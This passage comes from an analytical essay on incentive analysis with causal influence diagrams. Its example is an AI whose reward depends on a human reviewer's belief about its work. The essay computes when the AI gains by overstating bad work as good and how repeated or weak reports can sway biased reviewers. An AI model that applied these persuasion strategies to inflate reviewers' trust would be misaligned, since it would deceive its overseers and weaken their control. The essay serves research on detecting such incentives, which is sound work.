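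According to their working paper, a totally gullible receiver is best for the sender and a stubborn one who never updates is worst. The approval table seems to contradict the claim about gullible receivers, because the AI earns 0.6 from both the credulous reviewer and the Bayesian. The two amounts are equal because the AI has only two rules to choose from. If it could also report *good* every time, the credulous reviewer would approve everything and the Bayesian would approve nothing. The reviewer who neglects the base rate would also approve everything, because an uninformative report leaves her belief at 0.5, which is just enough for approval.

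A longer menu also changes the result for the conservative reviewer. Let χ be the weight she puts on her prior, so that χ = 0 for a Bayesian and χ = 1/2 for the reviewer in the table. After *good* under rule 2, her credence is 0.3χ + 0.5(1 − χ) = 0.5 − 0.2χ. This is below 0.5 for any χ above zero, so rule 2 cannot win her approval if she is even slightly conservative. Rule 1 still can as long as 0.3χ + (1 − χ) is at least 0.5, which is true up to χ = 5/7. The AI therefore prefers the truth to rule 2 when χ is above zero and at most 5/7. Above 5/7, no report wins her approval.

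But suppose the AI could choose any share *x* of bad work to report as *good*. The halfway reviewer approves if the Bayesian answer is at least 0.7, because 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.5. The AI reaches that figure by reporting *good* for 9/49 (about 18 per cent) of bad work, and she then approves about 43 per cent of the time. So the AI would overstate the quality of its work to her too, though less than it would to a Bayesian. The reversal in the table holds when the AI must choose between rules 1 and 2, but would disappear if it could choose any *x*.

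Her best-case approval rate is 0.3(1 − χ) / (0.5 − 0.3χ). It falls from 60 per cent at χ = 0 to 30 per cent at χ = 5/7, and approval is impossible for any larger χ. De Clippel and Zhang prove that less conservatism is always better for the sender when the sender's payoff depends only on what the receiver does. The reviewer diagram has no arrow from Q to U, so an AI that can choose any reporting rule does better with a Bayesian reviewer than with a conservative one.

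The ordering can change when the sender also cares about the truth. In one of de Clippel and Zhang's examples, an employee called Abe gathers information for his manager about a new venture that is equally likely to be sound or unsound. Abe gains 1 if he leads a sound venture and loses 2 if he leads an unsound one, but the manager will give the job to his colleague Bob if her probability that the venture is sound goes above 4/5. With a Bayesian manager, Abe has to keep his evidence weak enough to leave her at 4/5, and his best expected payoff is 1/4. With a manager who puts a weight of 1/10 on her prior, he can gather stronger evidence that would take a Bayesian to 5/6 but takes her only to 4/5, and his payoff rises to 3/10. More generally, de Clippel and Zhang show that for any two different update rules in a large part of their class, each is better for the sender in some problem.

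Which reviewer is easiest to exploit depends on the reward and the available reporting rules, so the table is not a ranking of reviewers from safe to unsafe.

### Telling her again

Another weakness of the conservative reviewer's zero under the credence reward is that it assumes the AI sends a single report. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) points out that earlier work on non-Bayesian receivers, including de Clippel and Zhang's, relied on the same assumption. The assumption is harmless for a Bayesian reviewer, because a single well-designed report can replace any sequence of reports, but a conservative reviewer's belief shifts a little further each time she hears the same thing.

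Azrieli and Das (2025), in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, show how a sender can take advantage of this. Applied to the reviewer, their method has the AI begin with an honest, conclusive report. If the work is bad, it stops, leaving her at 0.15. If the work is good, it sends a second conclusive report, and she moves halfway again, from 0.65 to 0.825. Her average credence is then

0.3 × 0.825 + 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.3525

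which is more than 0.3, although every report was true. If the AI goes on repeating the good news, the average approaches 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.405. The diagram need not change, because S can stand for the whole sequence of reports and D for the rule that generates it. What changes is the set of rules, and with a larger set the AI has an incentive that it lacked before.

The sender's influence is limited, because when the work is bad, a conservative reviewer's average credence can't exceed her prior, however many reports she reads. Azrieli and Das use this fact to bound what the sender can achieve, and in the reviewer example the bound is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51. Finding the best sequence is difficult even in simple cases. In their example, with a prior of 0.5 and the same halfway updating, repeating good news brings the average close to 0.625, but a more elaborate strategy that starts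 with a deliberately ambiguous report brings it to about 0.635.

They also prove that, when the sender's payoff is linear in the receiver's belief, a sequence of reports beats the best single report for any update rule with three properties: the receiver never rules anything out completely, repeated proof eventually convinces her, and her errors are not all in the same direction. The halfway reviewer has all three properties, but a reviewer who ignores reports lacks the second.

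### How people update

Economists have a standard formula that covers several biases at once. De Clippel and Zhang attribute it to Grether (1980) and call it the most common description of non-Bayesian updating. When the work is either good or bad, one can write it in terms of odds:

odds after the report = (likelihood ratio)^β × (odds before)^α

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the report if the work is good divided by its probability if the work is bad. Bayes' rule is the case where α = β = 1. If α is below 1, the person gives too little weight to the base rate, and at α = 0 she ignores it, like the reviewer in the table who starts from 0.5. If β is below 1, she infers too little from the report, which researchers call underinference.

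For a report of *good* under rule 2, the likelihood ratio is 7/3 and the prior odds are 3/7, so her odds after the report are (7/3)^(β − α). The AI's incentive under the credence reward therefore depends on which bias is stronger. If α = 1/2 and β = 1, her credence after that report is about 0.60 and her average credence under rule 2 is about 0.36, so the AI gains by overstating. If α = 1 and β = 1/2, her credence is about 0.40 and her average is about 0.24. Rule 1 still gives an average of 0.30 because its reports are conclusive, so the AI gains about 0.06 by being honest. If α and β are both 1/2, the biases cancel, and her credences under these two rules are exactly those of a Bayesian.

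Underinference in Grether's formula and halfway conservatism both describe someone who reacts too little to evidence. After *good* under rule 2, they give almost the same credence, 0.396 and 0.4. But with the credence reward, one produces an incentive and the other doesn't, because after *bad* the conservative reviewer's credence is 0.15, while that of the reviewer in Grether's formula falls to 0. Knowing that people underreact is therefore not enough to tell whether the AI has the incentive.

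Much of the laboratory evidence suggests that people underreact. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, describe Benjamin's 2019 review, which includes 500 experimental treatment blocks from 21 papers on the simplest kind of problem, with two possible states and two symmetric signals. Benjamin found that underinference was by far the more common error, and that it was worse when the signals were more informative. But in all of those papers that gave people a single signal, the signal pointed to the correct state at least 60 per cent of the time, and hardly anyone had tested weaker signals.

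Augenblick and colleagues ran an experiment with 500 participants and two decks of cards. The green deck had more spades than diamonds and the purple deck had more diamonds than spades. Participants saw one card and estimated the probability that it came from each deck. Almost all of them updated their estimates in the right direction, though by very different amounts. On average they underreacted to strong signals, as in earlier studies, and overreacted to signals that pointed to the right deck less than 60 per cent of the time. They treated very weak signals as about twice as strong as they were. Augenblick and colleagues propose that people can tell which way a piece of evidence points but have only a rough idea of its strength, so they assume it is moderate.

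A report of *good* under rule 2 has the same likelihood ratio as a spade when 70 per cent of the green deck is spades and 70 per cent of the purple deck is diamonds, so it falls in the range where participants underreacted. A second card experiment used priors of 1/4, 1/3 and 1/2, a range that includes the example's 0.3. Participants showed modest base-rate neglect and the same pattern of over- and underreaction. In Grether's formula these errors shift the posterior in opposite directions, so we can't tell from these experiments which rule would do better with a typical participant.

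They do suggest a different danger, which is that a rule could gain from reports that contain almost no information. Suppose a rule reports *good* for all good work and 90 per cent of bad work, so that its favourable reports have a likelihood ratio of only 10/9. A reviewer who treated them as twice as strong, which means squaring the ratio, would have a credence of about 0.346 after reading one, and she would read one 93 per cent of the time. Her average credence would be about 0.32, so under the credence reward this rule would beat honest reporting by 0.02. The gain is small, and it assumes that results with cards carry over to a case where a report of *bad* is conclusive.

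Augenblick and colleagues found the same pattern when they asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning as a game went on. The fans reacted too strongly to baskets early in the game, when a basket is weak evidence of the result, and too weakly to baskets in the last quarter. Prices showed a similar pattern on a betting market, across about 260,000 sporting events, and in roughly 20 years of S&P 500 options.

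Updating can depend on the question asked as well as on signal strength. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2022) gave people the same information and asked two kinds of question. Participants underreacted when judging the hidden state behind the signals and overreacted when revising a forecast of future outcomes. *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting* (Bastianello and Imas, 2025) describes the same split in the wider literature, where surveys of economic forecasts mostly find overreaction and inference experiments mostly find underreaction. If this carries over to code review, the AI's incentives could depend on whether the reviewer is asked if the code is good or if it will fail next month, even though the AI's reports are the same.

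The calculation also depends on the mix of reviewers, because an AI seldom knows which kind will read its next report. The model can represent this uncertainty with the exogenous variable at B. Suppose that under the approval reward the reviewer is equally likely to be Bayesian or halfway conservative. Rule 1 yields 0.3 with either. Rule 2 yields 0.6 with a Bayesian and nothing with a conservative reviewer, which also averages 0.3. The AI then has no incentive to control the reviewer's credence, although if it knew which kind of reviewer it had, the incentive would be 0.3 in either case. The incentive returns if one kind is even slightly more common, favouring rule 2 when there are more Bayesians and rule 1 when there are more conservative reviewers.

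We can't infer that proportion from an experiment with cards. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, trace both errors to limits on attention and information processing, and their model predicts overreaction when the environment is complex. Judging a batch of code is much more complex than judging which of two decks a card came from, so a reviewer who underreacts in the laboratory may well overreact when she reviews code.

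## What changes when only certain kinds of updating are allowed

People rarely know a reviewer's exact update rule, but they often know something about it. They may know that she takes reports seriously, or assume that she follows Bayes' rule. An assumption like this excludes some models of the diagram. The path test still gives the same answer, because the arrows haven't changed. But Theorem 18 is about all the models of a diagram, so it may not hold for just the ones that remain.

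### Soundness survives, but completeness may not

The criterion remains sound when only certain kinds of updating are allowed, because the soundness proof covers every model of the diagram, including those that satisfy the restriction. An engineer who finds no path through the reviewer's credence doesn't need to check again after learning whether the reviewer updates by Bayes' rule, with a bias, or not at all.

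Completeness guarantees only that at least one model has the incentive, and a restriction on updating may exclude that model. Suppose the reviewer is Bayesian, meaning she knows the reporting rule, starts from the true frequency of good work and updates by Bayes' rule. This assumption rules out the copying model used in the completeness proof, because all the work in that model is bad and its reviewer still believes a report of *good*. Proving that the path test is complete for Bayesian reviewers therefore requires another model.

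The theory of d-separation, the graphical property that guarantees independence, once had the same problem. Meek (1995) points out in *Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks* that an early proof that d-separation could not be improved on used Gaussian distributions, so it did not cover the case where only discrete variables are allowed. The conclusion also holds in that case, but it needed a separate proof.

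If the reviewer is Bayesian and the reward can be any function of her credence, the path test's result for B is still correct, in the sense that at least one model in the class has the incentive. The worked example's Bayesian reviewer with the approval reward is one such model.

If the reward must also equal her credence, no such model exists. By the law of total expectation, her average credence equals the frequency of good work under every reporting rule, so every rule yields the same average reward. The path test still flags B, which is a false alarm for this class of models.

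The same is true of any reward that is linear in her credence, and only of those rewards. If the reward is not linear, some pair of distributions of credences has the same average, equal to her prior, but different expected rewards. Each of them results from some reporting rule, as Kamenica and Gentzkow showed, so an AI that can choose between those two rules has the incentive. (This assumes a prior strictly between 0 and 1.)

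Assuming that the reviewer is Bayesian ties the function at B to both the function at S, which determines how likely each report is, and the distribution of Q, which determines her prior. If the share of good work rises from 0.3 to 0.4, a Bayesian's update rule has to change too. The definition of a model lets every function vary independently, and the copying construction relies on this freedom when it makes all the work bad and the reviewer easy to convince.

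A test designed for Bayesian reviewers and the credence reward could avoid the false alarm. Under those assumptions, the AI can raise the reviewer's average credence only by changing how much of the work is good, so the test would check for a directed path from D to Q. The reviewer diagram has no such path. It would have one if the AI could fix faults before reporting, and some models would then have the incentive. This test also uses only the arrows, but its user must know that B is a Bayesian's credence about Q and that the reward equals B, which the arrows don't show.

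### All, some or none

For a given diagram, variable and class of models, either all the models in the class have the incentive, only some do, or none do. The reviewer diagram gives examples of each case.

| Class of models | Models with an incentive on B |
|---|---|
| Every model of the diagram | some |
| Bayesian reviewer, any reward | some |
| Bayesian reviewer, credence reward | none |
| Credulous reviewer, credence reward, rules 1 and 2, some work bad | all |

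In the last class, the AI earns *p*, the frequency of good work, under rule 1. Under rule 2 it earns *p* + (1 − *p*) × 3/7, which is higher whenever *p* is below 1.

If a diagram has no path, the result is "none" for every class. If it has a path, the result for the class of all its models is always "some", because one of those models gives the AI the same reward whatever happens. For a smaller class, a diagram with a path can have any of the three results.

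### Is a flagged incentive nearly always real?

Someone might defend the path test by arguing that its exceptions are rare, because a path creates no incentive only if two numbers are exactly equal, and this hardly ever happens unless somebody arranges it.

The defence works well for the simplest diagram with a path through a belief, D → B → U. Let D and B each be 0 or 1, so that the human either is convinced (B = 1) or isn't. Let *a* be the probability that she is convinced if D = 1 and *b* the probability if D = 0. Let *u₁* be the expected reward when she is convinced and *u₀* the expected reward when she isn't. Then

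E[U | D = 1] = u₀ + a(u₁ − u₀)

E[U | D = 0] = u₀ + b(u₁ − u₀)

and the difference between them is (a − b)(u₁ − u₀). The AI has no incentive to control her belief only if this product is zero, which means that either its decision doesn't affect how likely she is to be convinced or her being convinced doesn't affect its expected reward. If all four numbers lie between 0 and 1, the possible models fill a four-dimensional cube. The ones without the incentive form two slices through the cube, which have no volume, just as a line has no area. Anyone who drew the four numbers at random from a smooth distribution would get a model with the incentive with probability 1.

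The argument seems to extend to any diagram with one decision and finitely many values. Finitely many probabilities describe such a model. For a given policy and alternative decision, the two sides of the incentive inequality are equal exactly when a certain polynomial in those probabilities is zero. The copying model shows that this polynomial isn't zero everywhere, and any such polynomial is zero only on a set of volume zero.

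Meek used this method to prove a similar theorem about independence. A probability distribution is *faithful* to a graph if its only independences are the ones that d-separation finds in the graph. Two variables can be independent even though arrows connect them, for example because two effects cancel. Meek proved that for discrete variables the parameter values that produce an unfaithful distribution have measure zero, the technical term for having no volume. Each extra independence holds only where some polynomial is zero, and a graph allows only finitely many of them. (Boeken, Forré and Mooij (2024), in *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?*, note that part of the original proof assumed a property that binary distributions don't always have, and that Meek corrected it in 1998.)

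A reward can depend on a decision without its average changing, so Meek's theorem doesn't establish that almost all models have the incentive. Everitt and colleagues prove only that at least one model has it, and there doesn't appear to be a published theorem that almost all models do.

Even if such a result existed, it would cover all models and might not apply to a smaller class. Boeken and colleagues give the same warning about faithfulness. They show that faithful networks are typical among all Bayesian networks with a given graph, in that every unfaithful network is arbitrarily close to a faithful one, and a small enough change to a faithful network leaves it faithful. They add that this does not directly imply the same for the restricted classes that statisticians often use.

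If the parameters of a class form a single connected region and the probabilities are analytic functions of those parameters, one faithful member is enough to make almost all members faithful. The polynomial argument for incentives has the same structure, with the copying model as the one member it needs. Extending the argument to a class of reviewers with parameters like these would therefore require at least one model in the class that has the incentive, and the class of Bayesian reviewers with the credence reward doesn't contain one.

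### Why exact equality isn't a freak

Boeken and colleagues illustrate unfaithfulness with a thermostat. When someone opens a window, the thermostat turns up the heating, and the extra heat exactly offsets the cold air, so opening the window has no net effect on room temperature. A randomly chosen heating system would almost never produce such an exact match, but thermostats are designed to do so.

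Bayes' rule also keeps the reviewer's average credence fixed. If the AI reports *good* more often, a Bayesian who knows this gives each such report less credence, and the two effects cancel exactly. In the shorter diagram D → B → U, if a credence can only be 0 or 1, then *a* and *b* are her average credences under the two decisions. Bayes' rule makes both equal to her prior, so *a* = *b* and the incentive is zero.

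The defence therefore depends on the distribution from which the reviewer is assumed to be drawn. Meek's result holds for any smooth distribution over the parameters, but the distribution isn't smooth if even one per cent of reviewers are exactly Bayesian. Real people aren't exactly Bayesian, but a designer who asks what would happen with an ideal reviewer has chosen a point on the slice without volume, and the rarity of such points doesn't help answer that question.

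The incentive can also disappear for a whole range of reviewers. Under the approval reward, for example, the AI has no incentive to control the credence of a conservative reviewer who puts a weight χ above 5/7 on her prior, because no report can get her to approve. If χ were drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, there would be a 2 in 7 chance of no incentive. This doesn't contradict the polynomial argument, which requires that the probabilities at each node can vary freely. Here a single number determines her update rule, and the reward jumps from 0 to 1 when her credence reaches 0.5.

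Models with an incentive close to zero are also common. If the four numbers in D → B → U are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the incentive can be as large as 1, but it is below 0.1 in about 62 per cent of models and below 0.01 in about 15 per cent. Almost all of these models technically have the incentive. Meek made a similar concession about faithfulness, suggesting that the interesting problems in learning from data come from near violations.

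Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, measured how common near violations of faithfulness are in linear models with Gaussian noise. They generated 10,000 random networks at each of several densities, drawing each arrow's strength uniformly between −1 and 1. They looked for partial correlations (correlations between two variables after adjusting for others) that were close to zero even though the graph allowed them to be large. In networks of ten variables with an average of two neighbours each, about 90 per cent had at least one such correlation below 0.01, and about 70 per cent had one below 0.001.

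Those percentages include a network if any one of its many partial correlations is small, so they overstate how often a single chosen effect is small. For a tree with *p* variables, where only one route connects any two variables, Uhler and colleagues prove that the share of networks with a partial correlation of at most λ is at least 1 − (1 − λ)^(p−1). With ten variables and λ = 0.01, this lower bound is only about 9 per cent.

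The results for stronger arrows are more relevant to the reviewer. Requiring every arrow to have a strength of at least 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 made near violations much rarer in trees. It made hardly any difference in graphs with many routes between the same variables, because large effects along different routes can still nearly cancel. The reviewer diagram has two routes from the reporting rule to her credence, one direct and one through the report, so her credence may respond strongly through both routes while its average barely moves.

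### Value of information can vanish in half of all models

For value of information, a related concept with its own graphical test, the defence fails even without a restriction to some class. Suppose an AI must choose between a short and a long explanation, and the better choice may depend on whether the reader already believes the conclusion. The AI would gain from observing her belief only if one explanation is better for readers who believe the conclusion and the other is better for readers who don't. If the long one is better for both, the AI can choose it without observing her belief.

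This example has four expected rewards, one for each combination of explanation and belief. If they are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, the long explanation is better for believers half the time and, independently, better for non-believers half the time. The same explanation is therefore better for both groups in half of the models, and in those models the observation has no value, even though the graph admits value of information.

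An instrumental control incentive in D → B → U disappears only when two averages are equal, but value of information disappears whenever the same action is better in both cases. This second condition is a pair of inequalities, which can hold throughout a region. In almost all of these models the expected reward depends on the reader's belief, so we can learn little about the value of observing that belief from a theorem about dependence like Meek's. For a similar reason, Everitt and colleagues could not base their 2019 completeness proof for observations on the one for d-separation.

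### What signs on the arrows add

People often know the direction of an effect but not its size. In 1990 Michael Wellman introduced *qualitative probabilistic networks*, which record this knowledge by putting a sign on each arrow. An arrow from A to B is positive if raising A, with B's other parents held fixed, never makes high values of B less likely, and negative if it never makes them more likely. Signs multiply along a path, so two negative arrows in a row make a positive path. When two paths connect the same variables, the total effect is positive if both paths are positive, but ambiguous, written "?", if one is positive and the other negative.

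The arrows in the reviewer diagram can only have signs if the reporting rules are ordered. Let D be the share *x* of bad work that the AI reports as *good*, and suppose it reports all good work as *good*. Rule 1 is *x* = 0 and rule 2 is *x* = 3/7. The arrow from D to S is positive because a higher *x* never makes a favourable report less likely.

Suppose that the reviewer does not react to the rule, that a more favourable report never lowers her credence, and that the AI's reward never falls as her credence rises. Then the only path with any effect runs from D through S and B to U, and every arrow on it is positive. A more generous rule therefore never lowers the AI's expected reward, whatever her prior, however far a report moves her, and however the reward increases with her credence. This covers both the credulous reviewer and one who treats every favourable report as a weak hint.

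The algebra resembles the product for the shorter diagram. If her credence leads to an expected reward of *r₁* after *good* and *r₀* after *bad*, moving from honesty to a share *x* changes the AI's expected reward by

(1 − p) · x · (r₁ − r₀)

This can't be negative, but it is zero if she ignores the report. The signs therefore give the direction of any incentive without proving that there is one. If we also know that some of the work is bad and that a favourable report increases the expected reward, the result for the class is "all", meaning that every model in which the AI can choose between honesty and some *x* above zero has an incentive to overstate.

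If a reviewer knows the rule and discounts the reports accordingly, her credence after a given favourable report is lower when *x* is higher, so the direct arrow from D to B is negative. The path through the report is still positive, so the combined sign is "?".

The worked example shows that a better way of combining signs would not resolve this. With a Bayesian reviewer, moving from rule 1 to rule 2 leaves the AI's expected reward unchanged under the credence reward, raises it under the approval reward, and lowers it if the reward is the square of her credence. All three rewards rise with her credence, so every arrow has the same sign in all three cases.

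## When a difference in updating changes the diagram itself

The path test ignores the function at the belief node but depends on the arrows into that node. The five reviewers in the worked example shared a diagram because it had an arrow for every input that any of them might use, though some used fewer inputs. Someone who knew which inputs a particular reviewer used could have left out the other arrows, and the test might then have given a different answer.

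### Arrows that a reviewer doesn't use

Two diagrams correctly represent the reviewer who ignores reports. The first keeps the arrows from the report S and the reporting rule D to her credence B, and its model makes B a constant function of S and D. The path test flags B in this diagram. The second diagram has no arrows into B, so the path test doesn't flag it. The two results don't conflict, because the first diagram also covers reviewers who respond to what they read.

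Both diagrams are correct because Everitt and colleagues let the function at a node ignore some of its inputs. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) draws an arrow between two ordinary variables only if the function at the second depends on the first. Under this stricter convention, the diagram with arrows into B is wrong for the reviewer who ignores reports, so the path test does distinguish her from the other four.

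The test still can't distinguish those four. The credulous reviewer's diagram needs no arrow from D to B, because she reads a report the same way whatever rule produced it, but the path from D to B through S remains. Changing the arrows into B changes the test's result for B only if it removes every directed path from D to B or creates one where there was none.

Deleting an arrow makes an empirical claim, and observing the AI at work may not be enough to support it. Suppose the AI has only two rules, "always report *good*" and "always report *bad*", and the reviewer's credence is high under one and low under the other. She might be responding to the report or to what she knows about the rule. Because the report always matches the rule, a diagram with only the arrow from S to B gives the same probabilities under every policy as one with only the arrow from D to B. The incentive criterion flags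 her credence in both diagrams but flags the report, S, only in the first. If she is responding to the report, using the second diagram wrongly clears S.

The pair of diagrams in Everitt and colleagues' appendix has the same problem, because one of them leaves out the utility arrow from a variable that affects utility. The diagrams in a second pair differ in the direction of an arrow between two variables, X and Y. The probabilities agree again, but only the correct diagram shows that Y can have a response incentive.

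An experimenter can settle the question about the reviewer by leaving the AI's rule alone, swapping the report before it reaches her, and seeing whether her credence changes. Kenton and colleagues generalize this test. To find out whether an arrow runs from one variable to another, they hold all the other variables fixed, vary the first, and look for a change in the distribution of the second. They prove that this procedure recovers the correct graph given the results of all such experiments.

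This condition is demanding, because the arrow from S to B can be deleted only if no report would change her credence under any rule. A reviewer whose credence stays the same after both *good* and *bad* might still update on a report that included a video of the code running. If the AI could send such a report, the arrow should stay.

### One belief or several

The reviewer may have beliefs about the AI as well as about its work. Let H be her credence that the AI follows rule 1, the honest rule, rather than rule 2, which also reports *good* for 3/7 of bad work. Suppose she can't see which rule the AI uses and starts out thinking them equally likely. Rule 1 reports *good* 30 per cent of the time and rule 2 does so 60 per cent of the time, so she expects a report of *good* with probability 0.45. If she gets one, her credence that the work is good rises from 0.3 to 0.3/0.45, or about 0.67, but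 H falls from 0.5 to 0.15/0.45, or about 0.33. A report of *bad* lowers her credence that the work is good to 0 and raises H to about 0.64.

| Average credence | Under rule 1 | Under rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The work is good (B) | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| The AI is honest (H) | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Now suppose that the AI's reward is B + 2.2H, with the weight chosen so that both rules have the same expected reward, 1.4. If one node stands for the pair of beliefs, the AI has no incentive to control it, because nothing it can do changes its expected reward. If B and H have separate nodes, the AI has an incentive to control each. When it follows rule 2, holding B at its value under rule 1 would lower its expected reward to 1.2, and holding H at its value under rule 1 would raise it to 1.6. These effects cancel when B and H change together, so the diagram with one node shows no incentive.

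The path test flags the combined node and both separate nodes, so splitting only adds detail in this example. In other cases, the test can flag the combined node but only one of the separate nodes. If the reward depends on B alone and her opinion of the AI's honesty (H) affects nothing else, the separate diagram has no path through H.

Leaving a belief out of the diagram is a more serious problem. Suppose the reviewer tests the code herself, so neither the report nor the rule affects B. The AI's reward, however, depends on whether she keeps using it, which depends on how honest she thinks it is (H). Without H, the diagram has an arrow straight from the report to the reward. The path test correctly rules out an incentive to influence B, and no other node stands for a belief, so the AI seems to have no reason to influence what she thinks. Adding H reveals the path from D through S and H to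 U.

The choice of variables affects incentive analysis in other systems too. Kenton and colleagues discuss a reinforcement learning system with two parts, a critic that estimates how much reward each action will bring and an actor that follows the critic's advice. The critic's utility is the accuracy of its estimates. If the diagram shows the critic as the only agent and the actor as an ordinary node, no path runs from the critic's decision through the state of the world to the critic's utility. The path test then finds no incentive to control the state, although the system as a whole is trying to control it. A coarser diagram, with a single agent and fewer variables, does show the incentive. The correct detailed diagram has two agents, so the single-agent definition doesn't apply to it, and Kenton and colleagues write that it would need a new concept of incentive.

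### A reviewer who has to work out the policy

So far the reviewer has either seen the AI's rule or used a fixed method for interpreting reports without seeing it. Many real reviewers can't see the rule but try to infer it, and they interpret reports differently as they learn more.

To represent this, we can have the AI observe the quality of the work before choosing what to report. The decision D is now the report itself, which the reviewer sees, and an arrow runs from Q to D. The AI's policy is the way its reports depend on quality. A model fixes the function at B before the AI chooses a policy and uses that same function to calculate every policy's expected reward. That works for a reviewer who believes everything or nothing, but not for one whose interpretation of *good* depends on the policy she thinks the AI follows, if that opinion changes with the actual policy. Adding an arrow from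 the policy to her credence wouldn't solve this, because she would then react to any change in the policy, even one she couldn't detect.

Suppose 30 per cent of the work is good, and the AI's reward is the reviewer's credence that the work is good. If she trusts every report, the AI does best by always reporting *good*, which earns it 1 each time, while honesty earns an average of 0.3. Once she realises that the AI always reports *good*, the report leaves her credence at 0.3, and the AI no longer gains over honesty.

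The process can settle in an equilibrium, where the AI's policy is the best response to how she interprets reports, and she interprets them by applying Bayes' rule to that policy. Suppose that in equilibrium the AI sometimes sends each of two reports, and that one leaves her with a higher credence than the other. The AI's reward depends only on her credence, so it would do better to always send the more favourable report, whatever the quality of the work. This contradicts the assumption that it sends both, so all the reports it sends must produce the same credence. Her average credence equals her prior of 0.3, so every report leaves her credence at 0.3 and carries no information.

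Economists call this setting cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* defines it as communication in which nobody can verify the information and lying carries no direct penalty. In the classic analysis, Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), a better-informed sender signals to a receiver, whose action then affects them both. In equilibrium, the sender divides the possible values of what it knows into ranges and reports only which range the true value is in. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes, full honesty is possible in equilibrium if the two sides have the same interests, but directly opposed interests always give the same payoffs as "babbling", an equilibrium in which messages convey no information. The AI's and the reviewer's interests only partly align. Both want her credence to be high when the work is good, but the AI also wants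 it to be high when the work is bad.

The result depends on the AI's freedom to lie. If it could stay silent but not make a false report, it would always reveal good work, because doing so takes her credence to 1. She would then infer from silence that the work was bad, so she would learn the quality every time, even though her way of reasoning and the AI's reward are unchanged.

The approval reward, which is 1 if her credence is at least 0.5, gives a slightly different result. If any report led her to approve, the AI would send only reports that did. Her credence would then always be at least 0.5, which is impossible because it must average 0.3. So she never approves. The reports can still carry some information, with one leaving her credence at 0.2 and another at 0.4, because the AI's reward is 0 for both.

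| What the reviewer knows about the policy | AI's best expected credence reward | AI's best expected approval reward |
|---|---|---|
| She sees it | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| She assumes it is honest | 1 | 1 |
| She works it out, in equilibrium | 0.3 | 0 |

The 0.6 comes from Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor example, in which the prosecutor commits to an investigation that the judge can see. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) discusses the advantage an agent can gain by committing to a policy before the game begins. Without commitment, an AI with the approval reward earns nothing from a Bayesian reviewer.

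In the same equilibrium, the AI may or may not have an instrumental control incentive, depending on how the reviewer would respond to a report she never receives. Suppose the AI always reports *good* and the reviewer, who knows this, keeps her credence at 0.3. If a report of *bad* would also leave her credence at 0.3, her update rule is constant and there is no incentive. If it would lower her credence to 0, the AI would lose 0.3 by sending it, so the incentive is present. Both reactions are consistent with Bayes' rule because the AI never reports *bad*.

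### Giving policies their own nodes

An ordinary influence diagram contains no strategic interaction because only one agent in it makes decisions, as *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) points out. A multi-agent influence diagram gives each agent its own decision and utility nodes. In such a diagram, the reviewer's stated credence B becomes her decision, so the function at B is now a policy that she chooses. An arrow runs from the report to B because she reads the report. She also needs a utility node, such as −(B − Q)², where Q is 1 for good work and 0 for bad. Her average utility is highest when she states the probability given by Bayes' rule.

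*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) adds a node above each variable. If the variable is a decision, the new node represents the agent's policy. Otherwise, it represents the probabilities that govern the variable. Arrows between these extra nodes show what each policy depends on. An arrow from the AI's policy to the reviewer's means that she may interpret reports differently if the AI adopts a different policy, even though she sees only the reports. Another arrow goes from her policy to the AI's, because the AI's best policy depends on how she interprets its reports. The two arrows form a loop, which the original diagram couldn't contain, so there may be several solutions or none.

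Each agent also has a *rationality relation*, which specifies the policy it might choose, or several if they are equally good, given everything its policy depends on. The relation usually specifies best responses, but Hammond and colleagues note that it can also describe an agent who settles for a result close to the best. A credulous reviewer has the same policy whatever the AI's policy is, so her diagram needs no arrow from the AI's policy to hers. In this notation, a reviewer who adapts to the AI and one who doesn't can have different diagrams, even if their original diagrams are identical.

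Hammond and colleagues' main example is a job market in which a worker is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, and a firm sees only whether the worker went to university. A job is worth 5 to the worker. University costs a hard worker 1 and a lazy one 2. In one equilibrium nobody goes to university, so the firm learns nothing from the lack of a degree and still believes the applicant has a 1/2 chance of being hard-working. In another, half the hard workers go and no lazy ones do, so an applicant without a degree has only a 1/3 chance of being hard-working. The firm observes the same thing in both cases but draws different conclusions because the workers follow different policies.

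The extra nodes also separate changes that other agents know about from changes they don't. Suppose a lottery sends half of all workers to university at random. If the firm knows about the lottery, it ignores degrees and hires everyone, and the average worker gets 4.25. If the lottery is secret and the firm keeps its policy from the equilibrium where half the hard workers go to university, it rejects a fifth of applicants without degrees, and the average worker gets 3.75. An AI that changes its reporting policy openly can likewise expect a different result from one that changes it in secret.

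These dependencies limit when the single-agent path test applies. Kenton and colleagues conclude that graphical incentive analysis is reliable only if none of the extra nodes for non-decision variables has an incoming arrow, which means that nothing in the system changes those variables' functions. A reviewer who adapts to the AI's policy violates this condition if the diagram shows her credence as an ordinary node.

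Suppose a manager never reads the latest report, but assumes each batch of work is as good as past reports claimed on average. In a diagram of a single batch, no arrow runs from the report to her credence, so the report passes the path test. But always reporting *good* would take her credence to 1 in the long run, while honest reporting would leave it at about 0.3. This doesn't contradict Theorem 18, because no model of that diagram describes her. The path reappears if the diagram includes the earlier batches, or if D stands for the reporting rule, as it did originally.

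The functions can also depend on each other. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding a recommender system for clicks predicted by a model of the user rather than for actual clicks, and their diagram of this design has no path through the user's later opinions. But Kenton and colleagues point out that if designers train the click predictor on data from past users, the way people's opinions change in response to posts affects the predictor, and therefore which policy earns the most reward. The original diagram is the same whether or not this dependence exists.

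### What the AI believes about the reviewer

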